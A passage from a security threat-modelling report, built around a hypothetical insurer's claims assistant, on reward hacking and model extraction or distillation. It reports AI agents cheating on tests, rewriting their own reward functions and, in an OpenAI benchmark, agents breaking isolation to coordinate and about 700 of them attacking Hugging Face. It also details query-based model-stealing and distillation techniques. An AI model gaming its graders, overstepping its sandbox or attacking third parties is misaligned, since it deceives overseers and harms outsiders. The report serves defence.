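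*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out an alternative definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it is hackable if the policy $\pi^*_R$ that maximises it does worse than the reference:

$$J_{R^*}(\pi^*_R) < J_{R^*}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is closer to a test that the insurer could run. The insurer could use the assistant from before reinforcement learning as the reference and have clerks grade a sample of claims from before and after. The best possible policy is unknown, so the insurer would have to use the one that training produced. But this definition excludes hacks that leave the assistant somewhat better than before but much worse than it could have been.

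The insurer would need to repeat the comparison throughout training, because a good result halfway through is weak evidence of a good result at the end. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Does training behave like an attacker?

The argument for including reward hacking in a security threat model is that the grader is an asset and that optimisation searches it for flaws much as an attacker would. If both premises are true, the grader seems to need the defences that the insurer would build against an attacker.

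The premise about the asset is hard to dispute for a grader that shapes training, but graders used only for testing matter too. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use benchmark scores to decide which model to deploy.

Training reinforces an answer that exploits a flaw in the grader as readily as an honest one, so a model can learn to reward hack without planning to. Yudelson and Ivanov saw this happen when they trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with weak graders. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a set of their tasks designed so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did.

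In unfamiliar environments, the same models searched for exploits much less thoroughly. They often tried the first one they came across and then stopped, even when a little more exploration would have found an easy one. The comparison with an attacker is therefore strongest for the grader the insurer uses in training, because the assistant encounters that grader thousands of times.

Finished models also hack graders without further training. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The models had instructions to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty test, so they could pass only by cheating. On tasks from real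 software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in the experiment cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Phan and colleagues object that an agent may take an obviously impossible task for a broken one and try to repair it, which isn't necessarily dishonest. Their own benchmark uses tasks that look possible. In one, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the pointer is counted as cheating only if it tries to open the file. Across ten categories of work, the overall cheating scores of nine current agents ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9%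 for Grok 4.7.

The overall scores don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers planted most of the opportunities and weighted every category equally. The results by category are more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research episodes and in none of those in five other categories. A model that doesn't cheat in one kind of work may evidently cheat in another, so the insurer can't rely on published benchmarks to predict whether an assistant that handles claims will cheat.

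Cheating can badly distort a measurement, as METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

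The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, although the runs were the same and only the rule for cheating had changed. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had accidentally included vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit in that way.

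The agents found a way to communicate through a shared service for installing software, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

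METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked. They were apparently not trying to steal the answers, since within hours of making contact they had worked out how to generate the correct string for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how an agent had obtained its string and to reject strings obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

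METR based its account of the motive on about 1,300 transcripts and a six-day visit to OpenAI by three investigators. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also lacked a small fraction of the relevant communications, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Still, the agents under investigation discussed the scorer at length in their messages and reasoning, so METR's general conclusion seems fairly safe.

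This matters for a threat model because an outside party was harmed even though there was no outside attacker. The insurer's assistant is unlikely to break into another company, but customers who lose valid claims would also be outside victims.

### How far the argument goes

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) concludes that in tests of hacking ability, the test environment must be more secure than the target. Otherwise the agent may find it easier to escape from the container than to find a subtle flaw in a well-written program. This seems right for agents that write and run code. The insurer can use a less secure test environment if its assistant has only a few narrow tools.

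The argument doesn't show that security measures are enough, because they do little against reward gaming. The hasty assistant crosses no security boundary when it closes cases, since the insurer allows it to do so, and even a perfectly secure grader would give it 0.95. The insurer needs a tampering defence strong enough to withstand an attacker, and a better measure of whether it has treated its customers properly.

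Reward hacking belongs in the threat model, although some security specialists would object that nobody intends any harm. The model has to describe what the assistant can reach and what raises its score, and modellers can do this without settling whether the assistant intends anything. Evidence about intent can also be ambiguous. In one of Phan and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened them in the next step.

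The insurer also can't deter an assistant with the threat of prosecution or ban it from the service, but it has powers over the assistant that it would never have over a burglar. It can record every attempt, change what it rewards and discard a bad version. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents had learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers. The insurer must be careful about what it rewards next. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less openly, developers may have trained them to avoid detection.

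Security catalogues such as NIST's often leave out failures that no attacker causes, but this decision about scope doesn't show that reward hacking is harmless. Some reward hacking also falls under the OWASP AI Exchange's definition of security, which is preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. An agent that reads hidden answers gains unauthorised access, and one that rewrites its tests makes an unauthorised modification, though reward gaming fits the definition poorly.

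### Can hacking in training lead to worse behaviour?

A closed case does limited harm, but a model that learns to cheat in training may behave badly in other ways too. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Their main finding, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), was that models which discovered reward hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov report that the misbehaviour included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

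Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four open models. They described three possible hacks to the models, either in the instructions or by training them on about 70,000 invented documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Most of the models learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The worst model misbehaved 14.8% of the time on average across six tests, mostly because it did so 71% of the time in a test on framing a colleague. For two of the four models, training on the invented documents increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. Part of the effect may therefore come from training on text about hacking.

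Yudelson and Ivanov didn't tell their models about any hacks, and let them discover the hacks during training. The models came to hack often, but their scores on the same six tests stayed near zero. This is good evidence that hacking doesn't always make a model malicious. It doesn't refute MacDiarmid and colleagues, because the training may have been too weak, as Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge, and their environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's.

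There is more agreement that reward hacking can lead to further hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, though in fewer than 1% of trials in new environments. Further training on honest behaviour didn't eliminate this. The review rates the evidence as a weak positive signal, partly because developers may never accidentally train models on such a series. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which training on deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked third parties' systems in simulations.

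If the insurer removes the early closures from training, it also prevents whatever they might have led to, so it doesn't need to know which result applies to its assistant.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

Hiding the tests is the simplest protection against tampering. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, it reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected value.

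To grade an agent that writes programs, the grader usually has to run its code, and the code may interfere with the grading. Houlamy and colleagues' SplitBench therefore decides the verdict outside the environment where the code runs. The agent works in one environment, and SplitBench copies the result into a fresh one for each test. A trusted program outside both environments holds the expected answers, sends in the inputs and compares the outputs with the answers. Even an agent that takes over the whole test environment can't find the answers there or declare that it has passed.

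Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 a task. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. They then had agents that knew all of the grading code, but not the answers, attack the converted tasks, and SplitBench blocked 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the successful attempts exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench.

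The 75% is more informative than another result, in which the original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks and SplitBench accepted none. The converted tasks had to reject all 429 to count as finished, so SplitBench's zero was guaranteed. The 75% also confirms that security can't fix a test that checks too little, because an agent can pass such a test without reading or changing anything.

The insurer's assistant currently sets the flag that determines its score. A separate program should decide whether a case counts as resolved, using records that the assistant can't write to, such as the payment system's. During training, each attempt should start in a fresh copy of the case system, with invented customers and no outside network. Copies of the assistant shouldn't share storage, because OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared service. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't have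 prevented that, because the agents were allowed to use the service, so the insurer also has to limit what the assistant can do at each destination.

### A score that is harder to game

The insurer can use random checks to bring the automatic score closer to the true one. Suppose clerks check a share $a$ of the closed cases, and a wrong closure that they find scores $-P$ instead of 1. A wrong closure then scores, on average,

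$$(1-a) \times 1 + a \times (-P).$$

The true score for a wrong closure is −1, and the average automatic score equals −1 when $P = (2-a)/a$. The penalty is the closest thing the insurer has to a deterrent, and it has to be 19 points if clerks check 10% of closures. The automatic score then agrees with the true score on average for every policy, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires.

The calculation assumes that clerks recognise every wrong closure they check and that the assistant can't predict which cases they will check. The insurer can prevent such predictions by choosing the cases at random after the assistant has closed them. Clerks' mistakes are a bigger problem. If they miss half of the wrong closures they check, the average rises from −1 to 0, the same as for passing the claim to a clerk, so the penalty no longer discourages the assistant from closing doubtful cases. The clerks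 have also become part of the grader, so training will reward case notes that persuade them. Rare, large penalties also make training noisier, so the insurer may need more claims to get a reliable result.

For these reasons the insurer needs a **held-out check**, a second sample of closures that clerks grade but that never affects the score. If 10% of closures are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 99.5% chance ($1 - 0.9^{50}$) of containing at least one wrong closure. The sample stops working as a warning if the insurer trains on it or keeps only the versions that do well on it.

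Clerks should also look at suspiciously high scores. If experienced staff settle 75% of claims without help and a new version of the assistant reports 95%, someone should read the claims it closed fastest before accepting that figure. This check takes little effort and can find blatant hacks, but clerks still need the random sample because an assistant that cheats on only a few claims will have an unremarkable score.

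Repairing the training tasks removes some of the pressure to cheat. Some claims can't be settled, for instance because the customer hasn't sent a document, and the assistant needs to be able to say so. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The insurer could test for this by giving the assistant invented claims with a document missing and counting how many it closes. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

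Monitoring a model's reasoning trace helps catch reward hacking but is not enough on its own, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes clear.

### What instructions can and cannot do

Clear instructions are easy to add and sometimes greatly reduce cheating. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing loose instructions with strict ones, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict instructions. On the larger software tasks, the strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Phan and colleagues found that reminders to work honestly often helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them.

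If the insurer forbids a hack during training but the score still rewards it, the assistant learns to break the rule. When Yudelson and Ivanov forbade hacks in the strongest terms partway through training, the hacking rate fell briefly and then recovered.

**Inoculation prompting** tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, in the hope that a model which hacks with permission won't learn to be generally disobedient. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a range of such instructions, from a request to hack because it helps to find weak environments, through a neutral description, to a warning that only dangerously misaligned systems would hack. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, inoculation was one of three measures that worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, along with preventing the hacks and adding varied safety training.

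Inoculation is meant to limit the wider effects of hacking, but it does not fix the score. An assistant that was allowed during training to close cases early might still do so with real customers. The insurer should fix the score first and consider inoculation only for hacks it can't find or remove.

### The entries for the "case resolved" score

Gaming and tampering need separate entries because the insurer tests for them in different ways. The "adversary" field describes the assistant's access and the behaviour that training rewards, without implying intent. The figures are invented and based on the assistant closing 40,000 claims a year.

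| Field | The assistant closes claims that it hasn't settled | The assistant reads or changes what grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The integrity of the score as a measure of proper claims handling | The integrity of the scoring program and its records; the confidentiality of the expected answers |
| Adversary and access | No outsider. Training rewards closures, and the assistant can write to customers and close cases | No outsider. Training rewards a higher score, and the assistant can use its tools in thousands of attempts |
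| Route | It closes a case early or talks a customer into withdrawing; the score rises; training makes this more common | It alters a record that counts towards the score, finds an expected answer, or gets information from another copy of itself |
| Guardrail and its place | In the score: random checks of 10% of closures, with a 19-point penalty. In the training tasks: an option to pass a claim to a clerk. Outside training: a held-out sample | Around the grader: a separate machine and records that the assistant can't write to. Around the assistant: a fresh environment for each attempt, invented customers, no outside network and no shared storage |
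| Test | At each stage of training, clerks grade 300 held-out closures and 100 invented claims with a document missing. The test fails if more than 6 of the 300 are wrong or the assistant closes any of the 100 | Before each training run, testers who know the scoring program but not the answers try to raise the score without settling a claim. The test fails if they succeed or if any data passes between two copies |
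| Residual risk | If 2% of closures are wrong, the 300-case check will still pass about 60% of the time, and about 800 customers a year will be affected. The head of claims accepts this in writing | An unknown flaw in the isolation software could expose the grader. The head of IT accepts this in writing |
| Event that triggers review | A change to the score, a sudden rise in closures, or more complaints from customers | A new tool, a more capable base model, or a change to the scoring program or its permissions |

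## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, unlike reward hacking, involves an attacker, who reproduces a model's parameters or behaviour using only answers he is allowed to request. He may therefore look exactly like a good customer.

### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski et al., 2020) classifies extraction by what the adversary obtains. Let $f$ be the original model and $\hat f$ the copy.

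| What the adversary copies | Definition | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | $\hat f$ has the same weights as $f$ | Someone who wants to study how the original works |
| Identical behaviour | $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ | Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original |
| Similar ability | $\hat f$ does the same task about as well as $f$ | A competitor |

Queries alone can't recover the exact weights of most neural networks, because different weights can compute the same function. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the network's answers stay the same. The adversary can at best find an equivalent set of weights, which would work just as well for him.

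Jagielski and colleagues also separate *fidelity*, which is agreement with the original, from *accuracy*, which is getting the right answer. If the insurer's assistant wrongly rejects claims for water damage, a copy with perfect fidelity rejects them too. A rival insurer would prefer a copy that decides those claims correctly, but a fraudster who experiments on a copy to find an invoice that fools the original needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original.

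### A model that three queries give away

Suppose the insurer also sells access to a small fraud model, a logistic regression with two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is the size of the claim in tens of thousands of pounds, and the second, $x_2$, is the delay in reporting it, in months. The model returns the probability of fraud

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

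Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the fact that every returned probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. This model has three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Returned probability | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What the adversary learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 11.92% | −2.0 | $b = -2.0$ |
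| (1, 0) | 18.24% | −1.5 | $w_1 = 0.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 31.00% | −0.8 | $w_2 = 1.2$ |

The three points must not lie on one line. If he had used (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), he would have learned nothing about $w_2$. A logistic regression with $d$ inputs needs $d + 1$ queries.

Rounding the probabilities hardly helps. From 12%, 18% and 31%, the adversary would calculate weights of 0.48 and 1.19, which are close enough for most purposes. Returning only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" works better, but he can still search for the line where the answer changes. If he starts with one input on each side and keeps halving the distance between them, he can locate a point on the line to about a thousandth of the original distance with ten queries. Two such points determine the line, so he can copy every decision the model will make with about 20 queries. These queries don't reveal the weights, because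 doubling $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves the line where it is.

Researchers have extended this to small neural networks. In many networks a neuron outputs zero until its input becomes positive, which puts a kink in the network's output at that point. As Cohen explains in *Security researchers develop first-ever functional defense against cyberattacks on AI models*, attackers can use thousands of queries to find these kinks and work out the weights layer by layer. Researchers at North Carolina State University proposed a defence that trains neurons in the same layer to resemble one another, so an attacker can't tell which kink belongs to which neuron. Nobody has publicly shown that such an attack can recover all the billions of weights in a large language model.

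### What a language model's scores reveal

Part of a large model can still leak. In its last step, a language model has an internal state $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's **hidden dimension**. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h.$$

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, each answer comes with 100,000 scores, all determined by only 4,096 numbers. The possible lists of scores therefore span at most 4,096 dimensions. In a toy model with two hidden numbers and five tokens, someone who has seen two lists of scores, neither a multiple of the other, can write every later list as a weighted sum of those two.

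In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this to measure the hidden dimension of commercial models. They collected the list of scores for each of many prompts and counted how many lists were linearly independent. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches $d$. The scores also reveal $W$, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Recovering this matrix for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, cost less than $20.

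The interfaces returned the probabilities of only a few top tokens, but they also let users raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore raise one token after another into the top few and see its probability. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces so that users could no longer combine the two features in this way. Few customers needed the combination, so the change caused little inconvenience.

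The attack gives a competitor some useful information about a model's size, but $W$ is only one layer, and the competitor couldn't process claims with it without the other layers. The insurer would lose even less, because it built its assistant on an open model whose hidden dimension is already published. If the insurer has already stopped returning probabilities to prevent membership inference, it has also removed the outputs this attack needs.

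### Training on another model's answers

**Distillation** trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to predict the next token as in ordinary training, except that the teacher wrote the text.

Distillation is old and mostly uncontroversial. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a small classifier on labels produced by a larger model. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face used it to build DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller and 60% faster than Google's BERT but kept 97% of its performance. In October 2024, OpenAI encouraged developers to distil its models through its interface and gave them instructions.

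**Adversarial distillation** means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, without permission, to copy its capabilities. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, authorised distillation may use the teacher model's internal probabilities or activations, while an adversary usually sees only its text. The adversary compensates by collecting a large number of outputs.

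Distillation is now a bigger threat than parameter recovery because it needs only the answers, and a provider can't stop returning those. The student can also differ from the teacher in size and design, so a rival can add the copied ability to a model it already runs.

A copied model may have a narrower range of abilities than it appears to. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' output was about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the collected answers hardly covered. This is reassuring for a company with a general model but rather worrying for the insurer, because a rival insurer only wants to copy claims handling, which is narrow enough for the collected answers to cover thoroughly.

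### Why distillers want reasoning traces

Suppose a customer's carpet is ruined and the assistant offers £1,400. The answer alone doesn't show how the assistant reached that figure. Its **reasoning trace**, the intermediate text it writes before answering, might show that it found the right clause, deducted £300 for wear and £100 for the excess, and corrected an arithmetic mistake. A student trained on the trace learns from each of these steps.

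Leading developers therefore usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and distillers try to obtain the full version. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may ask the model to write out its reasoning, criticise somebody else's, or explain in detail how it grades an answer. These requests also have honest uses. A teacher might want a worked solution, and many researchers use one model to grade another.

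In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI tested how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning traces help a student model trained to copy it. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned from what users normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. The others learned from the exact traces. The training tasks were coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI wanted to know whether skills useful for cyberattacks would transfer too.

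OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the students with exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, they led only when they could use the largest amount of computing tested, and with less computing, the other students did better. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of capabilities for cyberattacks. That seems right for a well-funded adversary, but the result also means that hiding traces removes only part of what a distiller can gain, because the visible answers are sometimes better training material.

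### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models, generating over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model.

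Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, tracing some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matching others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic there within 24 hours. Some of these claims came with corroboration from other companies, but outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them.

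Other American companies made similar accusations. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini. In September, OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI isn't sure whether all the operators belonged to the same group, and it didn't say how often the attempts succeeded.

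The US government supported the companies that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy.

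Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it supposedly used includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Perhaps they meant later versions of V3. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had released it openly under a permissive licence. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which rests on several companies' records, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists.

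### What a per-account limit sees

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. The insurer allows each partner 2,000 requests a day, so an account could send all 670 in one day and use only a third of its allowance. But usage varied widely between accounts. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account, and a per-account limit might have caught some of those.

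Other campaigns reported in 2026 varied a great deal:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 | Techzine |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | Tom's Hardware |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, over two days in July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 | Tom's Hardware |

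In the two shorter campaigns, the average account sent between two and six requests a day, fewer than many honest users send in a morning.

OWASP illustrates rate limits with a single attacker who needs 10,000 interactions and may send one a minute, which takes him about 167 hours. If he needs $Q$ requests and has $N$ accounts that can each send $r$ requests an hour, the time is

$$T = \frac{Q}{N r}.$$

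With $Q = 16$ million and $r = 60$, one account would need about 30 years, while 24,000 accounts would need 11 hours. OWASP also recommends a cap on total use across all accounts to counter distributed attacks. A large provider would struggle to set the cap low enough to stop such an attack, because it would also cut off honest customers.

Looking at requests one at a time doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives a typical example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. It would look harmless from any single customer, and became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so the useful evidence is in what accounts have in common, such as payment methods, timing and wording. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs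 from the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately.

The insurer has an advantage here because it can find out who its partners are. It signs a contract with each firm and can check that the firm exists, has customers and isn't owned by a rival. It should then set limits for each firm, and combined limits for firms with the same owner, however many keys they hold.

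### The defences and their reported results

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that distillers were collecting 90–99% less reasoning data from Claude than before. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three lines of defence.

The first controls where reasoning traces can be used. Providers that hide a trace may still need it when the conversation continues. OpenAI, for instance, encrypts it and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. Without breaking the encryption, distillers moved blocks into other conversations and got a model there to write out the contents. Independent researchers showed that a provider's weaker models could reveal the traces of its stronger ones, and reported this to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the providers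 acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the attack.

Anthropic now stops older, less protected models from reading reasoning traces from its newest ones. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that made the original request. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models tie each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. These are access controls, like the insurer's permission check at retrieval, and they work even if no program recognises the request as an attack.

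The second line of defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier two-stage system that Anthropic built against requests for dangerous information. A lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The whole system adds only about 1% to the compute used. The distillation classifier may or may not work the same way, but any two-stage design saves compute similarly, because the more demanding stage examines only a small part of the traffic.

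The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. If the insurer had 40 partners that each sent 2,000 legitimate requests a day, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block 80 of those requests every day. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but an honest customer may also pay for a request that the classifier wrongly blocked.

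The third defence is to ban linked accounts together. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. It says these measures turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so they lost it revenue.

Anthropic measured the reported reduction itself, and KultureGeek notes that nobody has audited it independently. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured amount would fall whether some distillers had given up or had found a route it doesn't know about. The figure covers reasoning, but OpenAI's study suggests that ordinary answers are valuable too. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

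In November, OpenAI published results from a test in which six attacking models adapted their attempts to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

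A miss rate of 0.2% would be poor protection for bank details, because one success in 500 attempts is enough to do harm. A distiller, however, needs many successes. Collecting 100,000 traces takes about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54%, but 50 million at 0.2%, which would be expensive and very hard to hide. Targeting the current request would raise the success rate to 0.9%, but the distiller would still need about 11 million attempts.

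These estimates assume that every attack does about as well as the average. If one method in 500 always worked and the rest always failed, the average would also be 0.2%, but a distiller who found that method would need only 100,000 attempts. OpenAI's attackers adapted, which makes such a gap between methods less likely, but OpenAI controlled both the attack and the defence. A breakdown by method would be more informative than the average.

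The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security mentions sending their requests to a less capable model without telling them. Either measure could spoil the data they collect without alerting them, although the agencies say some distillers check quality to detect such countermeasures. The insurer shouldn't use either, because if it suspected an honest partner, that partner's customers would get bad answers about their claims and nobody would know why. Refusing a request is safer because the partner can complain.

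Guardrails on the interface can't stop someone from buying records of other people's conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have been doing this. Every request in such a record came from a customer with a legitimate purpose, so there was nothing to detect. The insurer can forbid its partners from selling their records and limit how long they keep them, but it would have trouble finding out if a partner broke these rules.

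### How much does distillation explain?

The companies present distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one. A student model can learn to find software vulnerabilities from a teacher model's harmless coding answers without learning when to refuse. If the student's developer publishes its weights, nobody can recall them. Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, which it says Z.AI developed with cyber capabilities extracted from American models. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far.

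This argument is sound, but its importance depends on what the Chinese companies could have done without distillation. If Z.AI would have reached the same ability on its own a few months later, distillation brought the danger forward by a few months.

China rejects the accusations. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, its commerce ministry replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", and its foreign ministry complained of smears. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. The counter-charge has at least one example. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5 is openly available, so this probably didn't require fraudulent accounts.

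A more awkward objection is that the American laboratories trained their own models on pirated books and articles collected from the web without permission. A company that defends this as fair learning can't easily object when others learn from its model. The best reply is that fraudulent accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning go beyond reading publicly available material.

The law may make a similar distinction. LawAI, a research organisation, considers ordinary answers hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them, but thinks complete hidden reasoning would be different. Anthropic's September report alleges that Moonshot obtained such reasoning by getting Claude to turn protected reasoning back into full traces. The objection changes little for threat modelling, because the insurer's assistant is equally easy to copy whether or not the companies complaining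 about distillation have behaved properly themselves.

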